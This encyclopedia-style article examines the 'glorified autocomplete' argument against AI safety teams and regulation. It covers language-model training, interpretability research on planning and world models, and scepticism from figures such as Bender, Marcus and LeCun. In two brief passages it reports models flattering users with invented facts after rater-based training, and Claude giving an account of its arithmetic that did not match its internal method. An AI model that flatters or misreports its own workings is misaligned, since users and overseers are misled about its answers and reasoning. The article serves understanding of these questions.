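# Public scepticism of AI risk warnings and the "glorified autocomplete" argument against safety teams and regulation

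## The argument, its terms and who makes it

Scepticism about AI risk is doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is, or will soon be, dangerous enough to call for special precautions. Warnings of such danger come largely from people inside the field. According to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on, calls that nonsense. Some sceptics make the popular "autocomplete argument": today's AI only predicts text, much as a phone suggests the next word of a message, and a text predictor needs neither a staff of safety researchers nor laws of its own.

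### The systems and the warnings

The systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples) that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

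The first stage of training produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text, most of it from the internet. Base models are poor at answering questions. For an essay in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented president who resigned under fire in his final year. Further training, called post-training, rewards a base model for following instructions, pleasing users or solving problems, and turns it into a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

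An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or a code editor and left to work through a task in many steps. Piper used one, Claude running in her laptop's command line, to get her copy of GPT-2. She asked for a base model that would work on a weak computer and had it installed within five minutes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as developers release new ones.

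People who warn about AI are concerned about different dangers, including misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm, for instance by flooding an election with lies. Accidents can happen without ill intent. TIME's *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech* describes a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this last danger with the US Senate in July 2023. His written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), describes his research as the problem of how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". The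 autocomplete argument is strongest against warnings about loss of control, because a machine that only guesses words seems to have no aims to pursue. It is weaker against warnings about misuse, where a person supplies the aims.

The argument opposes two precautions. A dedicated safety team is staff whose main job is to study and reduce the dangers of an AI developer's own systems. It does not include people who work on product quality or public relations. Special regulation is law written for AI, in addition to the criminal and civil law that already covers every product.

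### From "stochastic parrot" to "glorified autocomplete"

The comparison is older than ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Emily Bender is a linguist, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until December 2020, when she left in a dispute with the company over the paper. They and their co-authors meant the phrase as a warning, and right after coining it they listed the harms they expected, including entrenched prejudice, easily produced propaganda for extremists and leaks of private data. Two years later the phrase was familiar enough for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to tweet "i am a stochastic parrot, and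 so r u".

Autocomplete was a useful comparison because nearly everyone had used it. In March 2023 the Boston broadcaster WGBH, in *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), explained chatbots by comparing them to the tools that finish words in emails and texts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the comparison as a criticism. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, an interview from the same year, he called language models "auto complete on steroids" and described one that had generated a false claim that Elon Musk died in a car accident in March 2018. The model had combined words that went together, since other people had died in Teslas and Musk ran Tesla. Marcus argued that a system able to check its words against the world would never have made this mistake, because Musk tweets every day.

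"Glorified autocomplete" has no obvious inventor. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* calls it "the critics' refrain", though the article's title contradicts it. The Cleverest's *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), a short blog post, uses a similar label but also calls text generators an existential threat to democracy. The idea behind these labels was still current in June 2025, when Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that chatbots work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper's essay, a reply to Harper, argues that he is wrong but agrees that the claim, if true, would be grounds for dismissing both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings.

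### The five premises

The label by itself settles nothing about policy. Getting from "it is autocomplete" to "it needs no safety team" takes several steps, and people who use the phrase usually leave most of them unspoken. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Mechanism: today's AI only predicts likely text.
2. Ability: such a system cannot understand, reason or plan.
3. Harm: so it cannot do grave harm.
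4. Pace: nothing much more capable is near.
5. Timing: safety work and rules can wait until it is.

Conclusion: dedicated safety teams and special regulation are unnecessary.

*AI is just a Text Processor* (Klapdor, 2026), a blog post of 16 September 2026, makes nearly the whole argument. Klapdor says the AI companies have built "text processors", tools that turn one piece of text into another, and that using this name makes "the doomerism more absurd". He cannot see how anything like intelligence could come out of a language model, which covers the part of the argument about pace. He only mocks the calls to regulate, illustrating them with a picture of two unimpressive children, one loosely restraining the other, over the caption "Hold us back, or the world gets it".

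Informed sceptics know that post-training exists, so a fair wording of the premise about mechanism has to account for it. Scott Alexander replied to Piper's critics in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten). He reports that they see the later stages of training as extra layers on top of a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. One of Piper's readers wrote more exactly that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of the predictions, and that almost all the information in the finished product was already in the base model.

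The argument fails if its premise about harm, pace or timing is false. If language models are weak but can still do grave harm, somebody has to prevent that harm now. If they are harmless today but far more capable ones are two years away, their present weakness is a poor guide to what a law passed this year will have to cover. And if capable systems are decades away but learning to make them safe would also take decades, waiting is still a mistake. The premises about mechanism and ability are only reasons for thinking the systems harmless. If the premise about mechanism is false, the systems might still be unable to reason, but a sceptic would have to show that by testing them and could not infer it from a description of how they produce words. A sceptic who loses one premise need not welcome every safety team and every bill, since there are other reasons for opposing them, which many people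 hold.

### Older objections

Scepticism about AI risk was around long before language models could hold a conversation. In 2009 a panel of the main American AI society, the AAAI, considered whether computers might one day design ever more intelligent computers, and reported "overall skepticism" about that prospect and about large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the panel in a survey of such doubts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, sorted the objections into six groups:

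- priorities, for instance that superintelligent machines are too far off, or that something else matters more;
- technical objections, such as "We can Always just Turn it Off";
- objections to safety research itself, including the claim that nobody can do it yet;
- ethical objections, among them "Let the Smarter Beings Win";
- objections he puts down to bias, such as the complaint that safety work only slows research down;
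- a miscellaneous remainder.

Yampolskiy was writing before ChatGPT, and he has no separate entry for the autocomplete argument or any heading that mentions text prediction. The argument's parts do appear in three of his groups. The claim about pace is among the priorities objections, as "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. The claims about ability and harm fit among the technical objections, next to "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans", "AI Can be Just a Tool" and "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us". The claim about timing is in the group about safety research, as "AI Safety Can't be Done Today".

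In a later survey with the same title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) group the objections by the kind of mistaken thinking they see in each. Two of the comparisons they quote illustrate the timing premise well. One is that nobody rushed to write rules for aeroplanes before working out how to make them fly. In the other, the computer scientist Michael Littman likens safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI is already in use, so safety and invention have to proceed together. This is a good answer to a sceptic who admits that present systems do damage or are forerunners of stronger ones, but a sceptic who denies both can still hold to the comparisons.

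Both surveys are partisan. Yampolskiy compares denial of AI risk with denial of climate change, and a scheme that sorts objections by type of error assumes that they are errors without showing it. Yampolskiy makes one distinction that is fair to his opponents. He accepts the word "scepticism" for doubt about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and no such system exists to test, and he keeps "denial" for people who see no risk even in systems already in use. By that standard, the premise about pace is scepticism and the premise about harm is denial.

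### Who holds what

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices in a debate that many people see as a clash of two sides. The autocomplete argument fits this description, because a low opinion of language models does not reliably predict opposition to safety rules.

Marcus has a low opinion of language models and thinks their weakness makes them dangerous. He told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that they had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In December 2025, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he doubted that they would ever deliver the promised revolution. He added that "you can't really align them", meaning that their makers cannot get them to reliably do what people intend. *Safeguarding AI* (2024), from New York University's Stern business school, similarly argues that language models are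 not a superintelligent threat to humankind but still create a range of immediate risks.

Others oppose special rules while thinking highly of the technology. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide written by the news agency AFP, describes a camp of "accelerationists" who regard technological progress as inevitable and good. Its best-known members are the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI. They accuse the people who warn about AI of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, which could be true however powerful the technology is. The political writer Michael Lind bases his argument on existing law. His *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) cites a post of 19 September in which President Trump promised to deal with bad uses of AI through "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". It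 also cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and who said that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. Her argument seems to assume that AI products can do harm.

| Who | Position | Source | Relation to the five premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | Language models have form without meaning, and developers should document their training data so that somebody can be held accountable. | Bender, Gebru and colleagues | Accepts mechanism and ability, rejects harm |
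| Gary Marcus | "Auto complete on steroids" is unreliable, and effective regulation of it is a matter for the whole world. | GZERO Media | Accepts mechanism and ability, rejects harm |
| Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with two of the leading warners | Warnings of existential danger are overblown. | eNCA | Denies the gravest harm |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | AI is a "normal technology" like electricity: transformative, but gradual and controllable. | Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* | Does not need mechanism or ability |
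| Donald Trump and Michael Lind | Existing law, modified where necessary, is enough to deal with AI. | Lind | Relies on existing law |
| Marc Andreessen and David Sacks | The campaign for regulation is the work of a well-financed doomsday "cult". | eNCA | Relies on distrust of those who warn |

Of the people in the table, Klapdor comes closest to holding all five premises. Bender and Lind have little in common, but they share a starting point. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as marketing, in a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. Lind likewise insists that there is no "one" AI, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or defence, and takes this as a reason against any comprehensive AI law. Bender objects that sellers of AI gain from the impression that one technology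 can fold proteins, play chess and write prose.

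## Whether "autocomplete" describes how these systems work

The autocomplete argument's premises about how language models work and what they can do both depend on the word "predicts", which is ambiguous. It can describe a model's output, what its makers trained it to do, or the calculation that turns its input into its output. Sceptics are right about the output and half right about the training. Researchers have only recently begun to study the calculation, and their findings so far are mixed.

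### Training to predict

A developer trains a base model on existing text. The training software feeds the model a passage, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. The calculation does not check whether the text is true, so a false sentence that the model gave a high probability produces a smaller loss than a true one that it gave a low probability.

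Predicting one token at a time sounds short-sighted, and many people conclude that a language model can take account of nothing beyond the next word. The mathematics does not support them. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

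If a writer opens with "The" in 10% of texts, follows it with "cat" in 2% of those and then with "slept" in 5% of those, the probability that a text begins "The cat slept" is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in ten thousand. The probability of any text can be calculated this way, even if its source is a mathematician who thinks for a year before writing down a proof. Sampling from a complete and accurate set of next-token probabilities for her would produce her proofs as often as she does. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the whole text, so training on tokens one by one amounts to training on whole texts. Producing one token at a time therefore does not by itself limit a system's ability.

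The chain rule guarantees only that the right probabilities exist, and a given network may be unable to compute them. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2024 objection by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that spends constant time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Hard problems take more steps than easy ones, but the network does much the same work per token on both. The objection is strong when the answer is a single token but weaker when the answer is long, because each token the model writes becomes input to its next run. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write out their working before they answer, and a model that writes five thousand tokens of working has run five thousand times.

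AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses a made-up case to argue that, contrary to a common belief, a model trained on human writing could become cleverer than any of the writers. In it, doctors record the histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. One patient, a bat farmer, comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. Recording this takes no insight, but predicting the word "fever" before it appears is much harder, and a model that consistently got such predictions right would need something like a theory of the disease. The case is limited evidence about real models, since a weak model can guess "fever" merely because the word often appears near "cough". The mathematics does not determine how far training takes a real model beyond such guesses.

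### Training for reward

Post-training gives the model a different target. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and 80% of the texts that discuss it give the wrong one. The table compares a model's average loss on this question in prediction training with its average reward if the developer gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one.

| Probability the model gives to the right answer | Average prediction loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
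|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 3.69 | 0.99 |

Prediction training settles at a 20% chance of the right answer, where the loss is lowest, so the model repeats the popular mistake as often as it appears in the training text. A model that nearly always gave the right answer would have about seven times the loss. Training on reward keeps raising that chance. The developer has the model answer the question many times, and the software raises the probability of the answers that earn a point, which are the right ones. At the start, about two attempts in ten are right. Rewarding them makes right answers slightly more likely in the next round, and the process continues until the model gives hardly any wrong ones.

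Post-training moves a model away from imitating text, though not always towards the truth. Much depends on how the model's answers are scored. When a program checks a sum or runs a piece of code, it makes no difference how common an error is. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human raters choose the better of two responses, then trained a second network to predict their preferences and grade the model. Raters can share common misconceptions or enjoy flattery. According to The New Atlantis, this kind of training can lead models to invent facts that a user might like to hear, and the base version of GPT-4 scored 90% on a microeconomics exam, while the post-trained version scored 77%.

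Kelsey Piper's comparison of GPT-2 and Claude in The Argument illustrates the change. She repeated her question about the president in 1880, this time adding "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a document and continued with text about a Mrs Taylor, who died in 1899 and had buried "the old question among the old documents". Claude wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes and, when Piper asked for a critique, pointed out that the first line did not scan. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of current systems comes from the work done after prediction training.

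Piper's comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and, as she says, is small enough to run on her laptop, so the contrast also reflects seven years of growth in size and data. The examination result for GPT-4 suggests that prediction alone can supply a good deal of knowledge. Piper also observes that a chatbot will write improbable text on request, and takes this to mean that prediction is something the system can do and not what it is. A sceptic can easily reply that improbable text is the likely continuation of such a request.

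Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, calls the newer systems "path-finders". A model rewarded for right answers learns whatever steps lead to them, even if no human writer ever took those steps. His description fits training on problems with checkable answers better than it fits training on raters' preferences, which rewards a pleasing reply however the model produced it.

The reader who told Piper that all language models "in all stages of production are next token predictors" has a point that neither Piper nor Adler refutes. The finished product still computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software still picks one. But post-training changes what the probabilities mean. In the worked example, the base model's 20% is an estimate of how often people write the right answer, while the post-trained model's 99% is only the chance that this system will give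 it. The reader also said that the information is already in the base model. That holds in this example, since the base model gave the right answer one time in five, though a user who needs the right answer would still notice the rise to 99%.

"Autocomplete" accurately describes base models and the form in which every language model delivers its output, but the products people use are not only autocomplete.

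### The octopus and the argument from meaning

Some sceptics base their case on the training data rather than on tokens, arguing that a system that has seen only text has learned from the wrong material. Bender and Koller (2020) make this argument most carefully in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out that intention from the form. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its training data don't include the things outside language that the forms relate to.

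They illustrate it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, where replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats a reply B used to give to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't give any useful advice. When Bender and Koller put the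 bear problem to GPT-2, its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", didn't help either.

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without ever showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to run one. They call the test absurdly unfair, and intend it to be, because the data never contained what the task requires. They argue that more text would not help because people keep having new things to say about a changing world, and the octopus from the first experiment would have to memorise an endless list of replies.

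*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* brought the distinction between form and meaning into the debate about the harms of large models. By 2025, a much blunter version of that distinction had reached general readers. Tyler Austin Harper, whom Piper quotes, wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all".

Bender and Koller claimed less than Harper. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and they explicitly exclude systems trained on other tasks, such as reading-comprehension tests, whose data include information about how pieces of text relate to each other. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs or records of interaction. They also accept that the tests programmers store with their code, listing inputs and expected outputs, give a system partial access to what the code means if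 its developer has equipped it to recognise them. Present-day products learn from images, from human ratings and from running programs to see whether they work. Even if the octopus argument holds for base models, anyone who applies it to those products has to show that none of this counts as contact with the world.

Part of the thesis can also be tested. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". AGI Friday reports a small test: if you cut a cube in half, how many faces does each half have? An old model from Meta gave the tempting answer of three, and current models get it right (six, if the cut runs parallel to a face). Such results count against the octopus thought experiment as a forecast of what chatbots would be able to do. They cannot refute the thesis itself, because its defenders can always reply that the test was not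 sensitive enough, or that the system had help from something other than text.

### The reply from prediction

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, countered the argument in a 2023 interview quoted by The New Atlantis, saying that a system that predicts the next token well must have grasped "the underlying reality" that produced it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on the American television programme *60 Minutes* the same year that a system has to understand the sentences to predict the next word. Both men think that text contains information about the world that produced it, and that the most efficient way to predict the text is to model that world.

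In 2017, Alec Radford at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. He later found that it had also become one of the best systems of its time at telling whether a review was favourable, though nobody had trained it for that. Knowing whether a writer is angry helps to predict what they will type. The case shows that training a model to predict text can produce an unplanned skill, which lends some support to the idea that good prediction requires understanding. It does not show that this is always so, because a model can also improve its predictions by memorising text or picking up shallow regularities, and language models do both.

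Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, objects that the label confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. Alexander regards this as a close analogue of training a model to predict the next token, yet a person who has learned arithmetic that way still just does arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a model that learned from predicting tokens need not operate by working out which token usually comes next.

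His analogy shows only that we can't infer how a model works inside from how it was trained. Some neuroscientists dispute predictive coding, which is a theory about brains, but the comparison with evolution would hold without it. Neither the analogy nor the "autocomplete" label is evidence about whether what developed inside language models resembles thought. Finding that out requires examining the models' internal workings.

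### What researchers find inside

Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the idea that language models are black boxes. It says that humanity understands them "perfectly well", since the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of code. Those lines describe how to train and run a network, but not what the billions of numbers inside a large network come to compute after training, just as instructions for growing a plant do not describe its cells. The study of those computations is called interpretability.

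In an early experiment in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from about 20 million computer-generated games of Othello. They gave it no rules and never showed it a board, yet more than 99.9% of the moves it suggested were legal. The team could read the state of each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input. When they altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the model suggested moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which Ma and Rui (2026) cite in *Where's the Plan?*, found that the encoding was simple enough to read and manipulate with linear arithmetic. Othello-GPT had seen only form, the lists of moves, but had built a working model of the board. A sceptic can fairly reply that the world is far larger than a 64-square board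 and has no complete set of rules.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside a commercial product, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They trained a substitute network to imitate parts of it, using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or rhyme. They then traced which features drove a given answer and checked the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in Claude itself. In one test, they gave Claude the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Texas became active along the way, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found signs of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both reasoning in two steps,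 from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and using something closer to memorised association.

The evidence from addition was equally mixed. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the total at about 92, while another used something like a memorised table of sums to compute the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, which was not the method it had used internally.

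The most direct test of the autocomplete label is a task that really is next-token prediction, such as predicting where lines will break in text with a fixed width. The model receives only a sequence of numbered tokens, which don't show how long the words are. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude 3.5 Haiku was breaking lines in the right places at every width. They found that it kept a running count of the characters in the line, encoded as a position along a twisting curve in six dimensions. Other parts of the network compared this count with the line width to estimate the remaining space, then compared that space with the length of the next word. When the researchers replaced the encoded count with a different one, the model broke the line in a different place. When they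 deleted the six dimensions, its predictions got much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. Alexander is right to cite this work against the label, because the model predicts the next token here by counting and subtracting, and a table of which words tend to follow which could not be used to work out when the line was full.

Planning is harder to establish. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a rhyming second line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also injected a word of their choosing at the line break in 25 poems, and the next line ended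 with that word in 70% of cases. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported the discovery as contrary to the view that models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines".

Lindsey and colleagues were more cautious. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases a biased sample of successes. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment, because Claude's internals are not public.

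In 2026 several groups tried to repeat it on models that anyone can download. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of these models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They computed the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. This usually changed both the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words before it. After a first line about a bird's wing, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that hidden planning is universal, present even in the smallest models they tested, though they describe it as simple and heuristic.

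Ma and Rui reached a narrower conclusion by testing where a model holds information about a coming rhyme and whether it uses the information there. In the larger models, they could identify the rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line followed the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, plus or minus about 15 points. The swap had almost no effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B or any other model they tried. Those models relied throughout on the rhyme word at the end of the first line, which suggests that they look back at it when needed rather than settling on a word in advance. In ordinary prose, the activations eight tokens before a word predicted it no better than its general frequency did.

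Other studies have found similar results. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) announced in April that he had replicated Anthropic's finding on two small models. In July he issued a correction, saying that the intervention worked only at the last token before the rhyme and had no effect at the line break. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen traced the circuits that larger models use to complete couplets and found that the models start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending trigger a rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict test, under which a model plans only if the same internal representation causes both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant"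 will follow, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

Together, these experiments refute the idea that language models merely look up which word usually comes next. Models compute things that appear nowhere in their input, such as the number of characters left on a line, and their output depends on the result. The evidence that they plan ahead is weaker than the headlines of 2025 suggested. It shows only some models planning, a few words ahead, on tasks where planning helps. All of these models are also much smaller than the frontier models of late 2026. The signal that Ma and Rui found at the line break grew stronger with size in all three model families they studied, but that is weak evidence about larger models that outside researchers cannot inspect.

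### Apple's puzzles

A model can also plan by writing out its working. In June 2025 a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty the team could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

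"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 Apple paper, compared reasoning models, including versions of Claude and DeepSeek, with similar models that answer without writing out their reasoning. The models without written reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on moderately difficult ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

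Sceptics took the paper as proof that reasoning models only imitate reasoning. Within days, Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, responded with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began as a joke and listed a Claude model as co-author. He pointed out that the Apple team had marked models down for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles, some of which had no solution. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the limit on answer length, and that models which could not list every move could write a short program that did. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published a few weeks later by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, partly supported both sides. The models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs of travellers when a solution existed, but they still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs,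 even when they worked in short stages that kept them within the limit.

The finding about the procedure holds up best, because following given instructions takes no ingenuity. It shows that those models were unreliable at long mechanical tasks, but not that they were unable to reason. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a list of 255 moves, and a person who wrote a program to do the job would seem to have understood the puzzle well. The models date from early 2025, and their successors have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so the exact puzzle size at which the older models failed is now only of historical interest.

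### What counts as understanding

Even perfectly clear experimental results would leave much of this dispute unresolved, because it is partly about definitions. Experiments can test whether Claude has a representation of "rabbit" before it writes the line, and whether a model can follow a procedure for 255 moves. Whether a representation that steers the next six words counts as "planning" depends on the definition. Maar and colleagues find planning in 23 models, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site in one. The two results are compatible because Ma and Rui use a stricter definition, which requires the plan to be active at the line break, where a look back at the rhyme word cannot explain it.

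The word "understand" is even more ambiguous. Bender and Koller define understanding as a link between words and a speaker's intentions about the world, and on that definition a system could in principle give flawless answers without understanding. AGI Friday uses a behavioural standard, under which any remaining distinction is "purely philosophical" if the same answers from a person would prove that the person understood. Piper suspects that many sceptics mean consciousness, and she asks why, in that case, they talk about token prediction. Harper's "cannot, and will not" reads like a forecast but works as a definition, because it leaves no room for a result that would change his mind.

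The premise about ability needs the behavioural sense, because it is meant to support the autocomplete argument's claim that these systems cannot do grave harm. The harm a system can do to a bank or a power station depends on its output, whether or not it understands what a bank is. Even if a sceptic is right that no language model understands a word, the sceptic still has to say which tasks this prevents it from doing.

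## How limited current AI systems are

Yann LeCun's claim that current AI has limited abilities is easier to test than most such claims, because he has listed the abilities he thinks it lacks. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, said in October 2024 that house cats have four things that frontier models lack: an internal model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and at least some ability to reason and to plan. He told the Wall Street Journal that language models have memorised so much that they can seem to reason when they are "merely regurgitating" their training data. TechSpot quotes him as saying that such systems prove "you can manipulate language and not be smart". He still called AI's impact on Meta "really enormous".

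### Reasoning and planning

A model cannot regurgitate the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so open problems in mathematics are a good test of LeCun's charge. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about functions that move the points of a space using polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if such a function stretches or squeezes volume by the same nonzero factor near every point, another polynomial function will undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. Others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

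The mathematician John D. Cook gives Claude no credit for this. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) calls it an inanimate tool in a mathematician's hand, "just like a piece of chalk". The comparison is weaker when the mathematician does less, and in another case from that summer the mathematicians did very little. Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude failed, but it increased the share of the hypothesis's cases that have been proved. It tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the checking to 60 subordinate copies of itself. Scientific American reports that the staff in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going" and to "believe in itself". Anthropic says Claude then offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

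A system that writes down its ideas, assigns the work and drops the approaches that fail is planning in the ordinary sense of the word. It can do this even if the model cannot plan ahead within a single run of the network, an ability for which the experiments on rhyming couplets found only weak evidence.

### Memory

LeCun's point about memory is stronger. A couple of days after the Jacobian result, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude corrected him, saying that nobody had found one. Training fixes a model's parameters and later conversations do not change them, so a language model does not learn from a conversation the way a cat learns from burning its paw on a stove.

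Developers get round this by having the software save notes and files and feed them back to the model when needed, which lets an agent continue a project for weeks. The products therefore have a kind of persistent memory, although the model itself does not, and anything not saved is lost. Good notes are enough for many office jobs, but they are a poor substitute for the skill a person gains from a year of practice.

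### Four tests and their scores

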